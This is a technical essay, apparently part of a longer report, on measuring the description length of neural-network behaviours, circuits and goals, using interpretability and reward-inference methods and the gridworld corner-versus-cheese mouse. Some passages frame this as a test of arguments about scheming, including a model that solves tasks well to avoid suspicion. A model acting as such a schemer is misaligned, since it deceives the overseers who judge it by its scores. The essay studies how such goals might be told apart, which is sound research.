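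Conditional complexity also doesn't count the effort of finding the program. An adapter program stores only the final weights, even if training them took 395,000 examples. A single training problem may be a very short description of a behaviour, even if researchers had to test many problems to find it. A low conditional complexity therefore doesn't mean that ordinary training would reach the behaviour quickly, or at all.

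The main problem for claims about goals is that a task score doesn't identify a goal. A model that solves maths problems to help and a schemer that solves them to avoid suspicion can both score 72.2%. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score by any means, so it is the same for both.

### Measuring the cost of two rival goals

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ran a comparable experiment with rival image features. Their networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was a reliable clue, and its colour was an easier one that usually agreed with the label. In some experiments, small watermarks gave further information to a network that memorised enough of them.

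To find the code length of a feature, they shuffled all the other features in the training data, trained networks on the result and measured the excess prequential code length. From this length and the errors that remained after learning, they predicted how many training examples a network with access to all the features would need before it switched from one to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments, although real networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change.

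Prequential coding counts a rule as simple if the learner picks it up quickly, so "training favours simple rules" could be true by definition. Marty and colleagues avoided this circularity by measuring the code length of each feature separately, then predicting which one a network would use when several were available, a prediction that could have been wrong.

A version for goals would have to measure how many bits it takes to make the same model pursue goal A, and how many to make it pursue goal B. Several things would need to be the same for both:

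- Both runs start from the same weights and use the same training code, so any bits for the script cancel out.
- The demonstrations cover the same states, including states where the goals require different actions.
- Training continues until the model pursues each goal equally well, as measured only in states where the two goals differ.

For the mouse, this means demonstrations with the cheese outside the corner, since otherwise one set could serve for both goals.

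Suppose a learner considers 122 rules: "go to the cheese" and "go to cell k" for each of the 121 cells. It gives the cheese rule half of its initial probability and divides the other half equally among the cell rules. All the rules break ties between equally short routes in the same way. With enough varied demonstrations, learning to seek the cheese takes 1 bit and learning to seek the corner takes 7.9, because the learner has to find out which cell. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the learner still considers the cheese rule 121 times as likely as the corner rule, but Langosco and colleagues' mouse went to the corner after training of this kind. The number of bits that this learner and the ten-rule learner need follows from the probabilities we gave them, so a claim about a trained agent requires a measurement with that agent's own network and training algorithm.

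The number of examples or bits a behaviour needs is harder to measure for agents that learn from reward, because Donoway and colleagues analyse only supervised fine-tuning. One could use demonstrations instead, but a goal that is easy to learn from demonstrations might be hard to learn from reward.

Carlsmith's rough estimate of the difference between two goals is 50 bits, which would be about 1% of the program that raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. It would be a much larger share of the examples alone, so this method could in principle detect it. But the prequential code length varies with the choice and order of the examples, and Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting that variation. Researchers would have to repeat both runs with many samples and orders, and show that the results differ more between the goals than within each.

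## The size of the circuit behind a behaviour

A network can learn a behaviour from a handful of examples and still use a large part of its machinery to produce it. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, try to find that part. They call it a circuit: a set of nodes (such as neurons) and edges (the connections between them) that suffices for the behaviour when the researchers ablate everything else, which means replacing its activity with something uninformative. The size of the behaviour's circuit is then

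size(ε) = min { number of edges in C : loss(C) ≤ ε }

where loss(C) is the loss on the task when only the circuit C is left intact, and ε is the threshold. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a task distribution, the set of inputs on which the circuit has to work.
2. Choose an ablation. One can set a node's activity to zero, to its average over ordinary inputs, or to its value on some other input.
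3. Choose a faithfulness threshold, either for how well the circuit performs the task or for how closely it matches the full network.
4. Remove nodes or edges for as long as the circuit stays within the threshold.

Unlike a pruned copy of a whole policy, a circuit only has to preserve one behaviour, so it can be much smaller.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in 2023 with an algorithm that removes edges step by step. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the algorithm's units are very coarse, such as entire attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. In the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one attention head has 393,216 weights and one neuron has 1,536. A circuit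 of two heads therefore contains more weights than a circuit of 500 neurons, so circuit sizes are comparable only if they are counted in the same units.

### Counting features instead of neurons

Neurons are often poor units too, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions in their activity, one for each concept. Dictionary learning is meant to recover these directions, called features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a layer's activity on each input as a sum of a few features from a long list, the dictionary. Researchers can then count the active features instead of neurons.

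Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, convert such counts into description lengths. To describe a layer's activity at one token, one names the active features and gives their values. The recipient also needs the dictionary. If k of N features are active, each value takes b bits, and n tokens share the dictionary, the cost is

bits per token ≈ log2(N choose k) + k · b + (bits in the dictionary) / n

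where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items out of N.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of a dictionary for GPT-2, an early language model, with 25,000 features. On average 65 are active, and each value takes 7 bits. Identifying the active features takes about 647 bits and recording their values takes 455, for a total of 1,102. Writing out the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. The features seem to shorten the description by almost 80%, though they don't reproduce the activations exactly. The paper's own total is 1,405 bits because it uses a simpler code that also records the order of the features.

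But the dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, or 134 million bits at the same precision.

| Tokens sharing the dictionary | Dictionary, bits per token | Total, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134,400 | 135,502 |
| 14,520 | 9,256 | 10,358 |
| 1 million | 134 | 1,236 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 1,102 |

Using the dictionary saves bits overall only after about 31,000 tokens, because the dictionary itself must also be described. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat its size as a fixed amount that a large dataset outweighs, which is reasonable for a language model's whole training set but less reasonable for a single behaviour or a small agent. The gridworld mouse has 14,520 states, so if its network had layers as wide as GPT-2's, describing one layer's activations in every state with this dictionary would take nearly twice as many bits as writing them out directly.

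Leaving the dictionary out of the count also favours larger dictionaries. For the ten-bit policies, a dictionary could give each of the 1,024 states its own feature. Only one feature would then be active at a time, and naming it would take 10 bits, whether the policy returns the first bit, computes parity or follows the random table. The random table's complexity would be in the list of what each feature does, which is not counted.

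A description with fewer active features can take more bits. Suppose features A and B occur independently, each in half of all inputs. If the dictionary contains just these two features, one is active on average and the description takes 2 bits. If it instead has features for "only A", "only B" and "both", the average falls to 0.75, but coding each feature separately takes 2.43 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues find that splitting features like this shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions came from a medium-sized dictionary whose features looked like pen strokes. Features in larger dictionaries resembled whole digits, and those in smaller ones resembled fragments.

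Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are features. According to Gao and colleagues, these circuits need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers between its attention layers) are as sparse a set of units as a sparse autoencoder's features. If that holds generally, one can count neurons instead, without training a sparse autoencoder.

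### Networks trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one per node, to minimize both the task loss and the number of remaining nodes. They fixed the activity of each removed node at its average over the training data. The threshold for task loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. They scored each model by the geometric mean of the number of edges in its 20 circuits, which gives a single huge circuit less influence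 than an ordinary average would. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The main components have 41 edges in total, including the circuit's 9.

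At the same loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones, where nearly all weights are nonzero. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Part of the gain from enlarging the model comes from measuring circuits by their number of edges, which ignores where the edges are. Gao and colleagues note that recording which weights are nonzero takes roughly L · log2(N) bits for L nonzero weights out of N, so each doubling of N adds about one bit per nonzero weight.

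The best evidence that these circuits describe real mechanisms is a correct prediction of when the full model fails. The circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested averages a signal over all the preceding text, so it should fail when the list is very long. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model also severely harmed performance on that circuit's task.

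Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have simple roles. They set one weight to zero, found where in the text this changed the model's predictions most, and had another language model write short Python rules for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work on ten samples of new text.

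| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. The four models ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the rules, although the percentages changed by up to 30 points. The rules could only refer to nearby words, so some weights may have simple roles that this method misses. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, so the edges in a nine-edge circuit are not necessarily simple.

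Small circuits in sparse models may reveal little about ordinary models. Sparse training rewards compact mechanisms, just as Saanum and colleagues rewarded compressible actions, so the results don't show that ordinary training favours compact mechanisms. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models.

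Circuits in dense models may look larger than they are. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", which are large connections between features that never occur together. They arise only because the features' directions overlap. If researchers could identify and remove these connections, the remaining circuit might be much smaller. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate activity between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect on a second task.

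### Different circuits that pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the smallest circuit may not be unique, using the example of a network that copies its input X into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone gives the right output when the other is ablated to zero. A stricter test, which changes one node at a time, identifies a single circuit. If the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the full network's output, but not the output of a circuit that contains only B. The same is true of setting B to 1 and a circuit that contains only A. Only the circuit with both nodes always matches the network, so the stricter test doubles the measured size from one node to two.

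*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that an exhaustive search of small networks found several circuits with zero error for the same behaviour, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. According to research reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), different wordings of one task can also lead to different circuits in language models. Having several circuits is less of a problem for measuring size, because two different circuits with nine edges each still give the same value. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also argues that a circuit should be relatively unique if it is also complete, meaning that it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. But a test of task performance alone doesn't check for completeness.

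A more serious problem is that pruning can create a behaviour through the choice of what to remove, as Drori (2026) found in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. He replicated the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, clearly in two tasks and only partly in a third. In one task, a circuit of about 10 nodes predicted "he" or "she" to match a name. He then changed the task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The network had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) recommends comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size, but the circuit for the "is"/"when" task would probably pass that test.

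The measured size also depended heavily on the method. The circuit for matching pronouns needed about 10 nodes when Drori set removed nodes to zero, but about 100 when he set them to their average activity. Circuits also grew much larger when he stopped the network from rescaling its activity after pruning, a step that amplifies the few remaining nodes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues that similarly found that seemingly minor choices have a large effect on faithfulness scores.

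Another of Drori's experiments closely resembles the corner-and-cheese problem. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun has to match the first name. Drori pruned the network using only sentences with one male and one female name, so "match the first name" and "choose the opposite gender from the second name" gave the same answers. When both names had the same gender, the full network gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they followed the second rule. Pruning with a different random seed could produce a circuit that generalised completely differently.

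Similarly, pruning a cheese-seeking mouse's network using only states with the cheese in the corner could leave a circuit that seeks the corner instead of the cheese.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Pruning can miss parts of a network that affect a behaviour, because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 5 to the score of an action and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes them together counts neither. Removing only one changes the score by 5. Parameter decomposition methods try to avoid this problem by requiring that removing any combination of the unneeded parts leaves the output unchanged.

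*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour per input. Bushnaq and colleagues' version splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-1 matrices, the same form as a rank-1 adapter's update. A second network estimates each component's importance at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importance to keep few components active. It also penalises any change in the output when an adversary weakens the unimportant components in the most damaging combination it can find.

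They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 components available, the decomposition used 9,972, and only 205 were active at an average position. By the formula used for features, identifying those 205 among the 9,972 takes about 1,436 bits. But writing out all 9,972 components takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the model has about 28 million weights outside its word embeddings. As with features, the description is short only for a reader who already has the components written out.

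The active components also don't fully reproduce the model. Keeping only the components with nonzero importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood a short adversarial search fairly well, but after 160 steps its output was very different from the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. According to a commenter on Drori's post, one reason is that an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. Still, the count of 205 probably leaves out some of what the model uses.

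### Has anyone located a goal?

These experiments concern language tasks, but researchers have also looked for circuits in an agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that guides a mouse through mazes, and identifies 11 channels (grids of activations that cover the image of the maze) that track the location of the cheese. To test this, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The swap changed the mouse's behaviour when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze. It sometimes had an effect even when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also respond weakly to something other than the cheese's location.

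This is good evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and uses that information to choose its moves. It doesn't by itself show that the channels hold a goal, because a mouse that runs away from the cheese needs the same information. If the channels set the mouse's target, writing a new location into them should send the mouse there by a sensible route from many starting points. Even then, the channels would only specify the location, and their connections to the actions would determine whether the mouse approaches or avoids it.

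The number 11 therefore doesn't measure the size of a goal, because a full circuit for reaching the cheese would also have to recognise the cheese in the image and find a way around the walls. In a comment on leogao's forum post (2025) about the weight-sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI system's high-level goals would presumably involve far more circuitry than the few neurons and channels needed to close a string.

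One could still compare the circuits of a corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse, using the same network design, ablation and threshold. The corner-seeker would probably have the smaller circuit because it doesn't need to track the cheese, but that would be a difference between their policies, not their goals.

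## The description length of a reward function

To compare the goals themselves, one can write each goal as a reward function and count the bits. For a trained agent, someone first has to find that reward function, usually by inferring it from the agent's behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, give the classical version, which looks for the reward R that achieves

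max over R of min over π of [ J(π_E, R) − J(π, R) ]

Here π_E is the observed agent's policy and J(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under R. The difference is zero when π is the agent's own policy, so the minimum is never above zero. The minimum equals zero only if no other policy has a higher expected reward than the agent's. In practice, the agent's policy only has to be near-optimal under the fitted reward.

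### One goal, several lengths

A fitted reward can be a table, a neural network, a program, a list of weights on chosen features, or a finite-state machine. For the goal "reach the cheese" in the mouse's 11 × 11 grid, these forms could have the following lengths.

| Form | Contents | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 0 or 1 for each of 58,080 pairs of state and move | 58,080 bits |
| Neural network | 1,000 weights (an invented size) at 16 bits each | 16,000 bits |
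| Program | "return mouse == cheese" | 176 bits |
| Linear weights | One weight each for "at the cheese" and "in the corner", at 16 bits | 32 bits |
| Finite-state machine | One state that pays 1 for the label "at the cheese" and 0 for "elsewhere" | 2 bits |

The last three forms are short partly because they leave out the definitions of their variables, features and labels. In the same programming language, the corner-seeker's goal is "return mouse == (0, 0)", which is also 22 characters long.

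### How a one-cell reward becomes a full table

Even within one form, many rewards express the same goal. The best-known example is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount and the potential Φ assigns any number to each state, except that states that end the episode get zero.

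Take a 3 × 3 grid with 22 possible moves. Entering the top left corner earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be the number of steps from the corner.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Into the corner | 1 | 0 |
| From 2 steps away to 1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| From 3 steps away to 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| From 4 steps away to 3 | 0 | −1.3 |
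| From 1 step away to 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| From 2 steps away to 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| From 3 steps away to 4 | 0 | 0.6 |

The shaped reward is positive for every move away from the corner and negative for most moves towards it, but the best policy is still to go straight there. Starting from the opposite corner, a mouse that takes the direct route gets a discounted total reward of −3.27, while one that moves back and forth forever between that opposite corner and a neighbouring cell gets −4.

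After discounting, the potential that each step adds for its destination cancels the potential that the next step subtracts. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

With a random potential, the table looks like a list of unrelated numbers. If the goal is a fixed corner, the mouse's 11 × 11 grid has 438 possible moves, so the table takes 3,504 bits at 8 bits per move. Someone who noticed the shaping would still need 960 bits to write down the potentials of the 120 other cells, while naming the goal cell takes 7 bits.

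### The shortest equivalent reward

A fitted reward's length is therefore only an upper bound on the complexity of the goal. A better measure is the length of the shortest reward in its equivalence class, the set of all rewards that count as the same goal.

One could treat two reward functions as equivalent when they rank all policies in the same order. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier proof that, in a fixed environment, this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. By this standard, "1 for reaching the corner" and "−1 for every move until you reach the corner" are the same goal. With a discount of 0.9, multiplying the first reward by 9 and shaping it with a potential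 of 10 outside the corner and 0 in it gives the second.

One could also require only that the rewards have the same optimal policies, which gives a much larger class. This class includes a reward for doing exactly what the agent does, like the goal that Hubinger and colleagues gave a bottle cap. That reward is just the policy in another form, so the shortest reward in the class can't be much longer than the shortest program for the policy. With unlimited computation, a planner of fixed length can also work out the optimal policy from the reward and a description of the environment. The two lengths therefore differ by at most a constant once the environment is known. For example, a short program that searches every line of play can play perfect chess, but it would take far too long to run.

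Sapora and colleagues say that a reward function is often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise it. This claim is reasonable for policies that must act quickly or fit into a limited number of weights, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for either constraint.

### Standard forms

A canonical form is a standard representative of an equivalence class. EPIC, a method from 2020 by Gleave and colleagues, computes one that removes potential shaping, and STARC also removes S′-redistribution. A simple version of STARC fixes some policy, such as moving at random, and replaces the reward for each action with

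c(R)(s, a) = average of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where V(s) is the total reward that the fixed policy can expect from state s. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the change in R. Both rewards in the 3 × 3 grid therefore have the same canonical form.

That form isn't the shortest to describe. With random moves as the fixed policy, it assigns 0.42 to entering the corner and six different values between −0.21 and 0.11 to the other moves, which all get zero in the original reward. Another version of STARC picks the equivalent reward with the smallest norm, but the usual norm adds up squares, so many small rewards can have a smaller norm than one large one.

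Canonical forms are more useful for checking whether two rewards express different goals. STARC scales both forms to the same size and measures the distance between them. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate was 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero, and 1.71 between the reward and its negative. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly but couldn't confirm that two were equivalent.

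### Searching for a simpler reward

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) searches the equivalence class directly. It adds a potential to a reward and adjusts the potential by gradient descent to minimise an objective. One objective is the average size of the reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards.

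One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 for a single goal square. The reward was disguised with three potentials: the distance from the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time.

The method did much worse on rewards learned in the same grid from demonstrations or from comparisons between behaviours. These rewards remained noisy and hard to understand. Since the method can remove only potential shaping, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learned rewards weren't just complicated versions of the true one. Even if the agent's goal is simple, the shortest equivalent of a fitted reward can therefore be long because the fit is poor.

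Neither measure is a length in bits. Specifying ten randomly chosen cells out of 100 takes about 44 bits, while specifying the left half of the grid takes only a few words. But a reward for entering the ten cells is five times sparser than one for entering the left half, so sparsity treats it as simpler. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses sparsity in place of simplicity, so it has the same problem.

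### Goals as short programs

A program can express goals that depend on a sequence of events, such as throwing a ball into a bin without leaving the rug. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games for a simulation of a child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games by hand into a small language with terms for relations such as "in", "on" and "holds".

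Of the 126 structures in these programs, the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and half appeared only once. A code that gives frequent structures shorter names would use about 3.4 bits for one of the five and about 9 bits for a structure that appeared once. The programs for these games are short partly because Davidson and colleagues designed the language around the games, extending it as they translated them. They say it isn't obvious how to write an abstract goal such as "I want to do well in school" as a program.

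Sapora and colleagues infer reward functions from an expert's behaviour, in the form of Python programs. They have a language model write candidate programs, keep the ones that best distinguish the expert's states from other states, prompt the model to correct the errors, and repeat. With GPT-4o, agents trained on the resulting programs in four simulated robot tasks earned 77% to 97% as much reward as agents trained on the true reward function.

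The search selects programs for fit, not brevity, so a program's length is only a loose upper bound on the goal's description length. If an agent learns poorly from a program, Sapora and colleagues ask the language model to rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's path. This can make the program longer even if the goal stays the same.

### People learn better from compressible goals

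*Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) varied the complexity of a reward function while keeping the difficulty of the policy constant. Subjects had to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. They saw a "goal" image after a correct press and a "nongoal" image after a wrong one, instead of earning points.

In one experiment, 54 subjects learned less well as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. In the next, the images were eight figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks, a single feature, such as being filled in, identified the goals. In others, subjects had to consider all three. The 51 subjects learned the keys better when one feature was enough (p = 0.002, a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations). Each goal figure appeared equally often in both conditions,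 so familiarity can't explain the result.

Molinaro and Collins think people first hold the goals in working memory and then replace them with a short rule, which frees memory for learning the keys. This doesn't apply directly to most artificial agents, which receive the reward as a number and don't have to recognise the goal. The subjects also didn't choose their goals, so the experiments test how well people learn to achieve a given goal, not which goal they would come to pursue through learning.

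Compressibility also depends on the learner. Molinaro and Collins classify the harder rule as "type VI", which in the standard scheme is the parity of three features, yet one line of code can express it.

### What unlimited behaviour leaves undetermined

Skalse and colleagues (2022) calculated how much of a reward function remains undetermined when an observer has unlimited data and knows how the agent makes decisions. They considered optimal agents and noisy ones, which choose better actions more often than worse ones.

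| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A noisy agent's action probabilities in every state | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| A noisy agent's trajectories | The same, plus the reward for anything the agent can't reach |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An optimal agent's trajectories | The same, plus most of the reward in states the agent never visits |

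A noisy agent reveals more because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse each action is.

If researchers observe an optimal mouse only when the cheese is in the corner, its behavior barely constrains the reward in all other states. Reaching the corner and reaching the cheese both explain what the mouse does, but countless stranger goals fit equally well. Choosing the shortest reward function would reduce the ambiguity, but only by assuming that the mouse's goal is simple, so the result couldn't be evidence that training selected a simple goal.

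Knowing the policy in every state doesn't solve the problem if the environment later changes. Suppose the floor becomes icy and the mouse slides two cells at a time. Nothing it did on the dry floor depended on the reward for such a slide. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can be equivalent in the old environment and still give completely different values to any action whose results have changed.

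### Short rewards that explain nothing

The shortest reward function is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it achieves the maximum in the classical formula for any agent. Adding a random potential to it gives a reward table that takes thousands of bits to describe but explains the agent's behavior no better.

Requiring the same set of optimal policies rules out the zero reward, unless the agent is indifferent between all its actions. Requiring only near-optimal behaviour doesn't rule it out, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward. A usable measure therefore has to weigh a reward's length against how well it predicts behaviour. Even then, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that the simplest combinations of a reward and a decision procedure include degenerate ones.

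### Concepts that a short goal relies on

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) describes a method for inferring rewards in the form of finite-state machines that read labels. In one example, an agent in a 4 × 4 grid has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order. If the agent acts differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must lead to different states of the machine, so the machine needs more than one state. The method looks for the machine with the fewest states that meets all such constraints.

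A machine with four states is enough for this patrol. Recording the next state for each combination of state and label takes 32 bits, and marking which of these 16 transitions earn a reward takes 16 more. The machine's inputs are room labels, so the description must also assign one of the four labels to each of the 16 cells, which takes another 32 bits. In a 100 × 100 grid with irregular rooms, the machine would still take 48 bits, but the labels could take 20,000.

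Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labels and the machine together. They prove that histories longer than |S| · u² steps can't rule out any further candidates, where |S| is the number of cells and u is the maximum number of machine states. For the patrol, the limit is 256 steps. They still define the minimal machine as the one with the fewest states, so the labels don't count towards its size.

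For a neural network, the description length of a goal depends on which concepts the network would have anyway. If the mouse's input is an image, "return mouse == cheese" requires a way to detect cheese, while the corner rule does not. If the network already detects cheese for other reasons, the goal's description only needs a pointer to that concept, as in Carlsmith's estimate. Otherwise, the description must also include the detector.

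Carlsmith's longer report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), points out that some arguments about simple goals assume that models differ in simplicity only because of the content of their goals. This is reasonable only if the models share the concepts those goals use. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner doesn't need to detect cheese, so the corner could be the simpler goal for that mouse, even though the programs for the two goals are equally long.

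## Scoring rival goals by total description length

A reward of zero everywhere is the shortest goal to state, but it doesn't help predict the agent's actions. One can compare goals fairly by adding the number of bits needed to state each goal to the number needed to record the agent's actions for someone who already knows that goal. A description in these two stages is called a two-part code.

Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains the idea by fitting curves to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to record. Passing a curve through every point removes those errors, but the curve then takes many bits to state. The total description is usually shortest for a curve between these extremes.

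### From bits to probabilities

For a goal g and a trace with states, the score is

score(g) = L(g) + L(actions | g) = L(g) − Σ log2 π_g(a|s)

L(g) is the length of the goal g in an agreed code. π_g is a noisy planner that finds the best action for g in each state and gives it a high probability, but leaves some probability for the other actions. Without that noise, a single suboptimal action would have probability zero, so its description length would be infinite.

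Grünwald says that once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, the only reasonable choice for the second term is the negative logarithm of the data's probability. The first term has no such natural choice, because it depends on the code.

The score is also a form of Bayesian inference. Suppose each goal has a prior probability proportional to 2^−L(g). By Bayes' rule, its probability after the actions is proportional to

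2^−L(g) · Π π_g(a|s) = 2^−score(g)

The goal with the lowest score is therefore the most probable, and a goal that scores k bits lower than another is 2^k times as probable. Randomness in how the environment responds doesn't affect the comparison, because it depends on the action and not on the goal behind it. The equivalence also shows that L(g) assumes longer goals are less probable. If one goal is 12 bits longer than another, the score treats it as 4,096 times less probable before the agent acts.

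### Corner or cheese

Suppose "go to the corner" takes 10 bits and "go to the cheese" takes 22, perhaps because the code has a symbol for the corner but has to define cheese. The planner gives a probability of 0.85 to its chosen move and 0.05 to each of the other three, so a correctly predicted move takes 0.23 bits to record and a wrongly predicted one takes 4.32. When the two goals predict different moves and the mouse makes one of them, recording that move takes log2(0.85/0.05) = 4.09 fewer bits under the goal that predicted it.

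Both planners move vertically first if two routes are equally short. The mouse starts in row 5, column 3, and the cheese is in row 3, column 6. The mouse goes up twice and then right three times. Both goals predict the first two moves, but the corner goal predicts that the mouse will then keep going up.

| | Corner | Cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | 10.0 bits | 22.0 bits |
| Two moves up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
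| Three moves right | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 23.4 | 23.2 |

Three steps are just enough to overturn the prior, making the odds 1.2 to 1 for the cheese. A fourth such step would make them 20 to 1. A real cheese-seeker that errs as often as the planner assumes would sometimes make the corner-seeker's move by mistake, so a step where the goals disagree gives 3.27 bits of evidence on average. The two planners choose different moves in 7,810 of the 14,520 states, so a few episodes with randomly placed cheese are normally enough. Thirteen steps at 4.09 bits each would outweigh even the 50-bit difference that Carlsmith roughly estimates between two goals.

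If the cheese is always in the corner, both planners choose the same move in every state. Each step then adds the same number of bits to both scores, so the corner goal's total stays 12 bits shorter whether the agent is observed for one episode or a million. The resulting odds of 4,096 to 1 come entirely from the description lengths assumed for the two goals.

Grünwald defends preferring short hypotheses only as a strategy for learning from limited data, and rejects the idea that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

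### When any goal is worth positing

Both goals may be poor explanations, so the comparison also needs a rival explanation that assumes no goal. The simplest one is a lookup table that stores the mouse's move in each new state. With four possible moves, each entry takes two bits, and repeat visits to a state take none if the mouse always makes the same move there.

The lookup table describes the five moves above in 10 bits, less than half of what either goal takes, so one short episode gives no reason to posit a goal. But each new state that a goal predicts correctly adds only 0.23 bits, 1.77 fewer than the 2 bits it adds to the table. The cheese goal therefore makes up for its 22 bits after 13 new states. Over all 14,520 states, the table takes 29,040 bits and the cheese goal takes 3,427.

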